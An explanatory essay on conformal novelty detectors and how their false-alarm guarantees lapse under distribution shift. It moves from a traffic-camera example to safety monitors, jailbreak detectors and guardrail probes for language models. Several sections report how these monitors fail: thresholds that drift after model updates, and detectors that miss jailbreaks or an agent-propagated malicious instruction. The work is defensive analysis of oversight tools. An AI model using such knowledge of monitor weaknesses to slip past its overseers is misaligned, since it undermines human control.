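# Whether a novelty detector keeps its guarantees under distribution shift

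## What a novelty detector guarantees and what it assumes

A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input to a system looks and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Machine-learning researchers also call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, and statisticians study much the same problem under the names outlier detection and anomaly detection. Older applications include medical diagnosis and detecting fraud and failing machinery. A newer one is screening prompts to language models. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, treat malicious prompts as outliers against a reference set of benign ones.

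A novelty detector matters for safety because a model can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data, often with no outward sign. In an arrangement called detect-and-abstain, the system acts on inputs that pass the detector. On flagged inputs, it withholds its answer or hands over to a person or a simpler mechanism. This arrangement depends on a threshold that has to be set using data from before deployment. If deployment data are different, which is the case the detector exists for, the threshold may not work as it did on the earlier data.

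### A camera at a crossing

For example, traffic lights at a road crossing might respond to a camera and a classifier that sorts whatever passes into cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians. The engineers add a novelty detector that scores each new image by the distance between its features and those of the nearest training images. The classifier controls the lights unless the detector flags an image, in which case the system abstains and a fixed timer takes over.

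The engineers can't tell from a distance of 7.3 alone whether an image is unusual. They therefore hold some images back from training, score them, and set the threshold so that only a small share, say 5%, score above it. These held-back images are the calibration set, and the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags is its false-alarm rate. Many practitioners skip this step. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes thresholds that people choose by intuition or by looking at a plot, with no way to tell how often normal observations will set off the alarm.

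Now suppose the engineers collected most of their images by day. Of 999 calibration images, 950 show the crossing in daylight and 49 at night. The training and calibration images come from the reference distribution, P, and the images the camera takes in use come from the deployment distribution, Q.

### Exchangeability, and how deployment breaks it

The textbook assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Calibration needs only the weaker assumption that examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines exchangeability through permutations and notes that i.i.d. variables are always exchangeable. Exchangeable variables are not always i.i.d., though. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because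 every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because the first card cannot also be the second.

If the engineers shuffle a month of images, then use 999 for calibration and one for testing, the shuffling guarantees that the thousand images are exchangeable. But when they calibrate in June and start using the system in December, the images from the two months haven't been shuffled together, so the engineers have to assume exchangeability, and that assumption may be false.

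It can fail in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. For example, more images are dark as the nights lengthen, but a bicycle should still be labeled a bicycle. Under concept shift, the correct answers to the same inputs change. For example, the city might decide to count electric scooters with bicycles instead of pedestrians. The images can stay exactly the same, so a detector that scores only images cannot detect the change.

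A detector that also observes a second variable can look for changes in the relation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, test whether one variable is unusual given another; in their example of rental bicycles, demand peaks around 8:00 and 18:00, so the same count can be normal at one hour and odd at another. Their theorem on false discoveries still requires the distribution of the conditioning variable to be the same in calibration and deployment, and they add the condition expressly to secure exchangeability. (They also report that the method tolerates certain shifts in practice, which is an empirical finding and no part of the theorem.)

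The order of the data also matters. Successive frames from one camera resemble each other, and Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that such serial dependence violates the symmetry required by the standard argument, even if nothing else about the scene changes.

### The conformal p-value

The standard way to turn a score into a controlled decision is the conformal p-value. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and S the score of a new input, with high scores meaning unfamiliar. Then

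p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (n + 1).

The p-value is the new score's rank, counted from the top, divided by the total number of scores, including the new one. An image that scores higher than all 999 calibration images gets p = 0.001, and one that scores near the median gets about 0.5. The detector flags an image when p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the engineers will tolerate.

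The claim is that an ordinary input has probability at most α of setting off the alarm. The proof is short.

1. The engineers fit the score function on the training images only. It therefore treats the calibration images and the new image alike, and if those n + 1 images are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 scores.
2. Assume no ties, and sort the scores from highest to lowest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places.
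3. The p-value is the place divided by n + 1. So p ≤ α exactly when the place is at most α(n + 1). The number of such places is α(n + 1) rounded down, and dividing by n + 1 gives a probability no greater than α.
4. If there are ties, the formula counts equal scores against the new input. That can only raise p and make an alarm less likely.

Exchangeability is the only assumption this argument makes about the data. It is the premise of step 1 and is used in step 2. The shape of P, the accuracy of the classifier and whether the score measures anything sensible do not matter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the same point about prediction sets, which rest on the same rank argument: the guarantee holds even if the model fits extremely poorly and the sample is small, and i.i.d. data are sufficient but not necessary.

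With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the detector flags an image when its score exceeds the 50th-highest calibration score, which places it among the top 50 of all 1,000 scores. An ordinary image has exactly a 5% chance of being flagged if there are no ties.

With only 18 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so a detector at the 5% level meets the false-alarm guarantee by never flagging anything. The 5% is also an average over the whole mix of inputs. Suppose the 49 night images have the 49 highest calibration scores. The threshold is then the highest daytime score, and the detector flags nearly every night image and almost no daytime ones. The false-alarm rate is about 5% over the reference mix but close to 100% on night images.

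### One calibration set

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over calibration sets, and the engineers have only one. If that set happens to contain unusually bland images, the threshold will be too low, and the false alarm rate on ordinary images will stay above 5% until the engineers change the threshold.

The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. For i.i.d. data and continuous scores, the share of P above each calibration score behaves like an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. The threshold is the 50th-highest score, so the true false-alarm rate is the 50th-smallest of 999 uniform draws, which follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution. Its mean is 50/1,000 = 0.05, and its variance is 50 × 950 / (1,000² × 1,001), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.007. The rate falls between 3.7% and 6.4% for roughly 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds the advertised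 5% for nearly half of all sets. At 100,000 ordinary images a day, that range is 3,700 to 6,400 false alarms. With 99 calibration images, the distribution is Beta(5, 95), and the standard deviation triples to about 0.022.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, illustrate the difficulty with a company that acquires one expensive clean data set and builds one detector from it. The ordinary guarantee is that detectors of this kind work on average across companies with different data, so it gives the company very little assurance about its own detector. They propose a p-value with what they call calibration-conditional validity. The user picks a δ in advance, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chance that an ordinary input gets a p-value of t or less is at most t, for every t at once. They get this by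 adjusting the raw p-value with concentration inequalities, which bound how far the distribution of scores in a sample can stray from the true one.

Guaranteeing the false-alarm rate for the one calibration set in hand makes the detector less sensitive. In a simplified version with a single threshold, 999 calibration images and δ = 0.1, the engineers would flag only the top 41 places of 1,000 instead of the top 50. The false-alarm rate then follows a Beta(41, 959) distribution, which averages 4.1% and exceeds 5% for fewer than one calibration set in ten. A bound that covers all thresholds together reduces sensitivity further. Bates and colleagues also require independence in addition to exchangeability for their high-probability bounds, which brings back the i.i.d. assumption that the rank argument had relaxed.

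Reusing one calibration set also makes the p-values dependent, which matters when an operator pools many of them to test whether any of the day's inputs were novel. Any two p-values for ordinary inputs have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates over many inputs. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to merge p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that if there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% Fisher test gives a false alarm about 20.5% of the time in large samples, and they supply a corrected critical value. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, keeps its guarantee despite the dependence, again on average over calibration sets.

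### Three promises

People who install a detect-and-abstain system usually want few false alarms, few errors among the answers it gives, and a high chance of catching inputs it cannot handle. They often speak of "a guarantee" without distinguishing these goals, although the arguments behind them are quite different.

The rank argument bounds the false-alarm rate. It needs a sample of ordinary inputs but no labels for the correct answers.

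The selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs. A false-alarm bound does not limit it, because a classifier can make mistakes on images that look familiar, such as one of a cyclist walking beside her bicycle. Engineers can bound the selective risk with a separate calibration. They label the calibration images, count the classifier's errors among the images that each candidate threshold would accept, and choose a threshold with a correction for sample size. The labelled images must again be exchangeable with those in deployment.

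The detection rate is the share flagged among inputs that should be flagged. Calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee this rate. Suppose the score is a random number that ignores the image. The p-values are still valid and the false-alarm rate is 5%, but the detector flags only 5% of snowstorms and 5% of overturned lorries. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the validity argument does not depend on how well the score discriminates. Lee and colleagues also separate the two, proving control of false discoveries and demonstrating detection power by experiment. The validity proof compares the new score with the calibration scores assuming that the new input is ordinary, so it does not cover novel inputs. Their scores follow some other distribution, from which the engineers have no sample.

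How well a detector identifies novel inputs therefore has to be measured, and the results vary. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors for unsafe inputs to language models from safe data alone. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random novel input scores above a random ordinary one, which does not depend on any threshold. One of their methods reached 0.937 on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.762 on those of a much smaller Qwen model. A simple classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993 across the six models they tested. These results are useful for the kinds of unsafe input in the test set, but they do not guarantee a minimum level of performance on other kinds.

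### The same assumption in language-model monitors

This applies to language models as well as to cameras and older statistical methods. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a language model's output as it is generated. A second model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below a threshold. The monitor is designed to detect unsafe output rather than unfamiliar input, but its calibration has the same structure and rests on the same assumption that the labelled calibration set is drawn exchangeably from the deployment distribution.

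They set the threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control bounds the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets. It takes the most sensitive threshold at which

(n/(n + 1)) × (false-alarm rate on the calibration set) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerated rate. For 999 safe conversations and ε = 0.05, this allows at most 49 false alarms in the calibration set, the same cut-off as the conformal p-value gives for the camera. The alternative uses an upper confidence bound, and keeps the rate below ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. It is more conservative and typically wants more data, much as with the remedy of Bates and colleagues.

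Their experiments also show that false-alarm control is only loosely related to detection. On a data set of harmful exchanges, with a scoring model trained specifically for it, the monitors caught nearly all unsafe cases. On red-teaming conversations (people trying to provoke harmful answers), with the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard as scorer, the detection rate stayed below 80%. The false-alarm rate stayed under control on both. In a test on mathematical reasoning, Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated scoring model with the generator's own token probabilities, and the detection rate fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5 at a tolerated false-alarm rate near 0.3.

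They do offer a bound on missed detections, but it requires calibrating on labeled unsafe examples from the same distribution as future unsafe outputs. Such examples are reasonable to collect for a familiar type of failure. A representative sample of novel failures would have to include failures nobody has seen yet, so the bound does not supply the missing guarantee for novelty.

With language models, changing the system can also break exchangeability, because the scores depend on the system as well as on its inputs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the temperature (the randomness of sampling) or quantization (the numerical precision of the weights) can disrupt the calibration even when the tasks stay the same.

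### The regress

The theorem behind the detector guarantees that the probability of an alarm is at most α if the new input is exchangeable with the calibration data. Assuming exchangeability does not make the test of a single input circular, because every significance test computes its error rate under the hypothesis it may reject. A detector with α = 5% that flags more than 5% of strange images is working as intended.

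Problems arise when the operator relies on the detector after conditions have changed. Suppose winter raises the share of night images from 5% to 40%, and the camera's detector now flags about 40% of all images. If the classifier works well in the dark, these flags are false alarms at eight times the advertised rate, and the timer runs the crossing for most of the evening. If the classifier works badly in the dark, the flags are useful detections, but they occur only because the score happens to respond to darkness, which no theorem guaranteed. Wet roads and headlights might also produce images that the classifier misreads but that receive normal scores. The system would accept these images, and the bound on selective risk would not protect against the errors because it also assumes exchangeability.

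So a novelty detector's guarantees assume that the shift it is meant to detect has not occurred. They apply while the inputs resemble the calibration data, which is when the operator needs the detector least. Calibration also provides no signal that the guarantees have lapsed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its own coverage theorem "gives no certified warning when that assumption breaks".

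One response to distribution shift is to watch the detector with a second monitor. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, does this for classifiers that screen language-model traffic. He describes these classifiers as assuming stationarity, meaning that future inputs will resemble those of the calibration period. His monitor compares a sliding window of recent scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. He sets the alarm threshold using simulated streams without shift. On heterogeneous production traffic, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless he recalibrated it on representative traffic. The second monitor therefore also depends on representative calibration data, as would a third monitor added to watch it.

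## How shift changes the false-alarm rate

The camera's 5% false-alarm rate depends on a threshold and a distribution together. The engineers freeze the threshold in June, and from then on the rate depends on how many ordinary images score above it. Assume for the moment that every deployment input is ordinary. With t as the frozen threshold,

realised false-alarm rate = Q(score > t),

which is the share of the deployment distribution above t. If Q also contains novel inputs, the same expression applies to its ordinary part alone. An input is ordinary here if the system should answer it, so that an alarm would be a mistake. At the crossing, that means an image the classifier reads correctly. For a filter on language-model traffic, it means a harmless prompt.

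### A bound from total variation distance

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. This distance limits the realised rate as follows.

1. "The score exceeds t" is one event among all the possible ones. Its probability under Q is therefore at most TV(P, Q) higher than its probability under P.
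2. By the rank argument, its probability under P is at most α on average over calibration sets.
3. If the deployment inputs are independent of the calibration set, the realised rate is at most α + TV(P, Q), again on average over calibration sets.

For a single calibration set, the true false-alarm rate that set gives under P replaces α. By the same reasoning, the rate can fall by at most TV(P, Q).

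Some detectors come close to the bound. When winter raises the share of night images from 5% to 40% and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.35 and the bound is 40%. The camera's detector has a false-alarm rate of about 40%. A detector that scores images at random has the same bound, but its rate stays at 5%. This gap is possible because total variation includes every difference between the two distributions, even those that don't change the share of inputs the detector flags.

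The engineers can seldom use the bound, though, because they would need to know TV(P, Q) before they have any images from Q. Even with such images, the distance is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Two batches of a thousand camera images have no image in common, so the event "this image is in the December batch" separates them perfectly, and a naive estimate of the distance is 1 even if nothing has changed. The engineers could instead sort the images into groups and compare the groups' sizes, but ten features with ten levels each make ten billion groups, and a coarser sorting can hide differences and make the estimate too low.

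Using scores instead of images reduces the problem to one dimension, and the bound still holds for the distance between the two score distributions. But engineers with a sample of ordinary December scores don't need the bound, because they can count how many exceed t. The bound is also loose for strict targets. At α = 1%, a distance of 0.04 allows a fivefold rise in the false-alarm rate.

### A Gaussian example

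Suppose the ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution at calibration. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a threshold of 2.326 gives 1%. If every ordinary score rises by 0.5, the false-alarm rate at the 1.645 threshold rises to about 12.6%, the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 1.145. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the rate rises to about 13.6%, the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 1.645/1.5, or about 1.097.

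| Ordinary scores in deployment | Rate at threshold 1.645 | Bound α + TV for α = 5% | Rate at threshold 2.326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 3.4% |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 1.6% | 24.7% | 0.24% |
| Standard deviation grows to 1.5 | 13.6% | 24.4% | 6.0% |

The bound is nearly the same for all three shifts, although one of them lowers the false-alarm rate. The stricter threshold is also more sensitive to shift in relative terms, because it lies further out in the tail. The wider spread multiplies the 5% rate by 2.7 and the 1% rate by 6.

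A detector that flags too many ordinary inputs fails closed. At the crossing, this means the timer takes over when the classifier could have handled the input. A lower false-alarm rate does not break the guarantee, which only sets an upper limit, and would be welcome if novel inputs kept their scores. But a change in lighting or in the model is likely to move their scores too, and a detector that flags too few novel inputs fails open. Suppose novel inputs score N(2, 1) at calibration, so that 64% of them exceed the threshold of 1.645. If all scores fall by 0.5, the detection rate drops to 44%. If all scores rise by 0.5, the detection rate rises to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 12.6%.

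AUROC is the same in all of these cases, because adding the same amount to a novel and an ordinary score does not change which is larger. In the example, it stays at 0.921 after a shift of any size in either direction. An operator therefore cannot infer from a steady AUROC that the threshold still gives the false-alarm rate it was chosen for. AUROC does fall if only the ordinary scores rise, because they then overlap more with the novel ones.

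### When the model changes and the inputs do not

In the preprint *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this kind of drift in language models. Their detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to score how harmful a prompt looks. They trained it on labelled harmful and benign prompts, so it is not a pure novelty detector. But they set its threshold much as the camera's engineers did, so that about 1% of held-out benign prompts score above it. They then replaced the language model with another release and kept the probe and the threshold.

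The prompts stayed the same, so the total variation distance between the prompt distributions before and after the update was zero. The false-alarm rate could still change because the update altered each prompt's score. The bound based on input distributions assumes a fixed score function, so after a model update only the bound based on score distributions applies.

The study covers 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim ran two of the updates on a second data set, making 18 cases. In each case they trained five probes and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part that set the threshold and another that tested it. They count a case as failing closed if the false-alarm rate at least doubles, and as failing open if it falls to half or less.

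Ten of the 18 cases failed closed and one failed open. The false-alarm rate rose most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, going from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112, which was still the largest AUROC change in any case. The case that failed open was an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model. The false-alarm rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier value and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

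Minor releases can also change the threshold's false-alarm rate. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 roughly tripled it, although AUROC changed by only 0.0002. The two models' internal representations scored above 0.99 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, at every layer the study examined.

The detection rate rose in all ten cases that failed closed. In the largest, it went from 39.6% to 79.1%, and an operator who tracked only detections might have mistaken the update for an improvement. The increase came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using the new model's scores on stored benign prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to its target and the detection rate fell to 35.1%.

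Fewer cases crossed the twofold line at a 5% target, with five failing closed and one failing open. The largest rise was about fivefold, down from about fifteenfold, which is consistent with the Gaussian example. But a looser target isn't necessarily safer. Shire and Kim also tested whether the rate missed its target by more than the choice of calibration prompts would explain. It did in two of seven updates at the 1% target and in six of seven at 5%. They do not know why the two tests diverge.

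Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model to compare kinds of training. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. They suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run.

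The 18 cases do not show how often updates break thresholds in general. Eight of the ten that failed closed belong to a first group of nine, which the researchers chose without setting a selection rule in advance. Most updates in that group replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The researchers chose the other nine cases by a rule they set before scoring anything, and three of those failed. The two groups also differ in how the models process the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failures.

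### Checks after a model update

Most of the drift came from changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores, the same two quantities as in the Gaussian example. Shire and Kim took the benign scores from before an update, gave them the mean and standard deviation of the scores after it, and compared the resulting false-alarm rate with the actual one. For the second group of updates, they registered their predictions in advance. The predicted change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 tests at various layers, and in 17 of the 22 tests where the rate had moved appreciably. Adjusting the mean alone came that close in only nine of those 22.

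This suggests a check that requires no new labels. The operator runs the stored calibration prompts through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, μ₁ and σ₁, to compare with the old values, μ₀ and σ₀. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-alarm rate has changed by a factor of about

G = [1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The check raises a flag if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

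Shire and Kim compared this estimate with other checks in 156 tests, which cover the first group of nine cases at many layers. One check flags an update if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the score at which the old and new cumulative distributions differ most. An operator can also count how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold.

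| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above t | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most but raised false alarms on almost half of the undamaged cases. The test's distance is total variation restricted to events of the form "the score exceeds some value". This makes it more relevant to a threshold, but the test can still respond to a clear change in the middle of the distribution when almost no scores cross t. The estimate and the simple count performed about equally well, and Shire and Kim give no confidence intervals for either.

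These figures apply when the model changes but the population of prompts stays the same. If the users change and the model does not, re-scoring the stored prompts gives the same scores as before, so G equals 1 no matter how much the real false-alarm rate has changed. The operator then needs either new inputs known to be ordinary or a test that works on unlabelled traffic.

### When the inputs change

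Noise on images is the simplest case because experimenters control how strong it is. In the peer-reviewed paper *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. They set its thresholds on clean images and tested it on images with random noise. They kept only images for which the noise didn't change the classifier's prediction, so no alarm was needed.

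With noise of 4/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range, a 5% threshold still flagged between 4% and 5% of images, but at 32/255 it flagged 17.5%. The 1% threshold was again more sensitive, flagging 12.4% at that noise level, about twelve times its target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mild changes in brightness and contrast left the rate near 5%, but severe pixelation and Gaussian noise raised it. When Yun and colleagues reset the threshold using images with the same change, the rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4% for all five changes tested.

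Ordinary differences between data sets can affect the false-alarm rate as much as artificial laboratory noise. In the preprint *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) on each of four chat models. For each of the 20 combinations, they set a 5% threshold on 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

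On WildChat, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK is the closest of the five detectors to a novelty detector, since it flags prompts whose internal signature differs from that of benign examples. Its false-alarm rate was close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts, on the model for which Tehabsim and colleagues report this check. On ToxicChat, its rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models.

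Part of the excess could come from the small calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that calibrating on 200 prompts could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% by chance, and most of the combinations exceeded that. They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat sets of the same size and got lower false-alarm rates than with Dolly, which suggests that the kind of prompt is the cause. Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts, and some of the benign reference examples for two of the detectors, including MTK, also came from Dolly.

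The only exception on WildChat was the HiddenDetect detector on a Mistral model, which flagged just 1.6% of benign prompts. Whether the false-alarm rate ends up too high or too low therefore depends on the detector and the model as well as the prompts. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rates back toward 5%, but the detectors usually caught fewer jailbreaks. For example, a linear probe on Llama 2 caught an average of 95.4% across twelve families of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold, but 70.5% with the new one.

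A change of format can be enough to make a threshold unreliable. In the single-author preprint *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. The guardrail scores how closely an agent's reply resembles the stored messages the agent has read, because a malicious instruction can spread by getting agents to copy it. But users often have good reasons to ask for a quotation or a filled-in template, so many ordinary replies also closely resemble those messages.

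Xiao tested replies from two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each model, he set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, with a false-alarm target below 2%, and none of those replies raised an alarm. He then tested 192 new replies for each model from the same four types of task, but with reworded requests and new formats for the stored messages. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.81%) and 69 of Sol's (35.94%). In an earlier test that reused the calibration templates, the calibrated threshold had produced no false alarms.

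Xiao changed the wording and the formats together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Each set of 192 replies also comes from only 24 request templates, which makes the samples effectively smaller. The percentages show that the threshold did not transfer, but they are a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on real email, partly because half of the tasks involve heavy copying by design. The guardrail also missed more attacks at the high, calibrated threshold. It caught only one of the 19 replies from Luna that passed a working malicious instruction on to later agents, compared with 11 at its default setting.

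In the preprint *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied probes that warn when a robot is about to fail. A model controls the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. An ordinary input is an attempt that will succeed, and a false alarm is any warning during such an attempt. To test several sizes of shift, the team held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as pushing a button, in 14 runs on simulated tasks.

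With a constant conformal threshold and a 10% target, the average false-alarm rate was 9.3% on new attempts at familiar tasks and 15.6% on unseen tasks. A second conformal method, whose threshold varies during the attempt, gave 9.8% and 14.9%. Rates on unseen tasks differed widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points for the constant threshold and 9.4 for the varying one.

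Even without shift, the constant threshold met its 10% false-alarm target in only eight of the 14 runs on familiar tasks. This is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average, since with 66 to 90 successful attempts for calibration in each run, the true rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

Podolinsky and colleagues also used a more cautious method, Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support both a false-alarm target and a detection target. At false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%, it returned no threshold for four to seven of the 14 runs, and at 10% it returned none for any run. Where it returned one, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target in every run on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of runs on unseen tasks. Some of this resilience comes from a safety margin. At the 15% target, the actual rate on familiar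 tasks averaged 5.3%, so it could nearly triple before exceeding the target. The guarantee covers only familiar tasks. Several runs also shared the same unseen tasks, so the 14 results are not independent.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the share of each class changes while the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose the camera's threshold flags 2% of cars, 3% of lorries, 10% of bicycles and 15% of pedestrians. If the calibration images are 60% cars, 10% lorries, 20% bicycles and 10% pedestrians, the overall rate is 5%. On a summer weekend with 30% cars, 5% lorries, 45% bicycles and 20% pedestrians, the overall rate rises to 8.25%, although the images within each class look the same.

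Under label shift, the engineers have a tighter bound than total variation gives. The overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them, 15%, whatever the mix of classes. If they raised the threshold until the detector flagged at most 5% of each class, the overall rate would stay within 5% under any label shift, though the detector would catch fewer novel inputs. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix would reduce the number of novel inputs missed, but the engineers would have to know the mix.

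A change in how common novel inputs are does not affect the false-alarm rate, which counts only ordinary inputs. It does change what an alarm means. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an alarm is genuine:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of inputs that ought to be flagged, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d = 64% and f = 5%, as in the Gaussian example, about 11% of alarms are genuine if 1% of inputs are novel, and about 59% are genuine if 10% are. In their experiments, the share of failures on unseen tasks sometimes differed greatly from the share in the calibration set, and this was the main reason their lower bound on this probability failed there.

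The mix of novel and ordinary inputs affects the false-alarm rate if operators set the threshold on unlabelled traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method of this kind that resets the threshold after a model update so that it keeps its old rank among the scores of recent traffic. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-alarm rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold higher. The false-alarm rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the detection rate fell to between about 20% and 32%. When a quarter of the traffic was harmful, the probe caught less than 7% of the harmful prompts.

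## Why no detector can promise to catch every kind of novelty

When a threshold drifts, engineers can reset it with fresh ordinary inputs. They can't correct the detection rate this way, because it depends on novel inputs, which they have no sample of. More ordinary data doesn't remove the problem, because engineers can't determine exactly which images are ordinary from a finite sample. If they could, they would be able to flag everything else, but novel inputs can fall anywhere the sample did not cover.

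### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose the engineers reduce each image to a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for their 999 ordinary images are spread evenly over that range. At least two different situations could have produced these numbers.

1. In world A, ordinary images fall evenly over the whole range, and novel images fall far outside it, at 2.
2. In world B, ordinary images avoid one tiny gap, a millionth of the range wide. Every novel image falls at a point y inside that gap.
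3. Even in world A, the chance that any of the 999 images lands in the gap is only about 0.1%. The engineers therefore almost always see the same kind of data in both worlds and build the same detector.
4. An image at y is ordinary in world A and should pass. In world B it is novel and the detector should flag it. The same detector has to be wrong about y in one of them.

A detector might flag y by luck, but the gap could be anywhere in the range. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate in world A flags 5% of the range, so a gap placed at random has a 5% chance of falling in the flagged part. For some gaps, then, the detection rate is no higher than about 5%, which is no better than scoring images at random. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the gap can always be narrower.

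This simplifies a proof by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They measure the error rate, counting both false alarms and missed novel inputs. Let π be the share of novel inputs in deployment and p the probability that the detector accepts an image at y. The error rate is at least πp in world B and, averaging over the possible positions of y, at least (1 − π)(1 − p) in world A. These bounds both equal π(1 − π) when p = 1 − π, and no detector can guarantee a lower error rate in every such world. If 1% of inputs are novel, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 0.99%, while a system with no detector has an error rate of 1%.

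Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which is easiest to see with separate types of image. Suppose 2,000 types are ordinary and 1,000 are novel, and the engineers have seen 1,000 of the ordinary ones. Half of the 2,000 unseen types are ordinary and half are novel, and every way of dividing them is equally possible. If the engineers flag everything they haven't seen, they catch all novel inputs but also flag half of the ordinary ones. If they can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of ordinary inputs, they can flag only a tenth of the unseen types, and on average they catch a tenth of the novel inputs. The theorem applies whenever problems like this of every size are possible, because any sample is then too small for some of them.

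### When ordinary and novel inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can learn detection from ordinary data alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if, as the sample grows, some algorithm's performance converges to that of the best available detector, at a rate that holds for every pair of ordinary and novel distributions under consideration.

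If any pair of ordinary and novel distributions is possible, novelty detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap. For example, a very foggy image might show an ordinary car or a type of vehicle that the classifier has never seen. The system should accept such an image if unfamiliar vehicles are rare and abstain if they are common, but engineers can't tell from ordinary images how common they will be.

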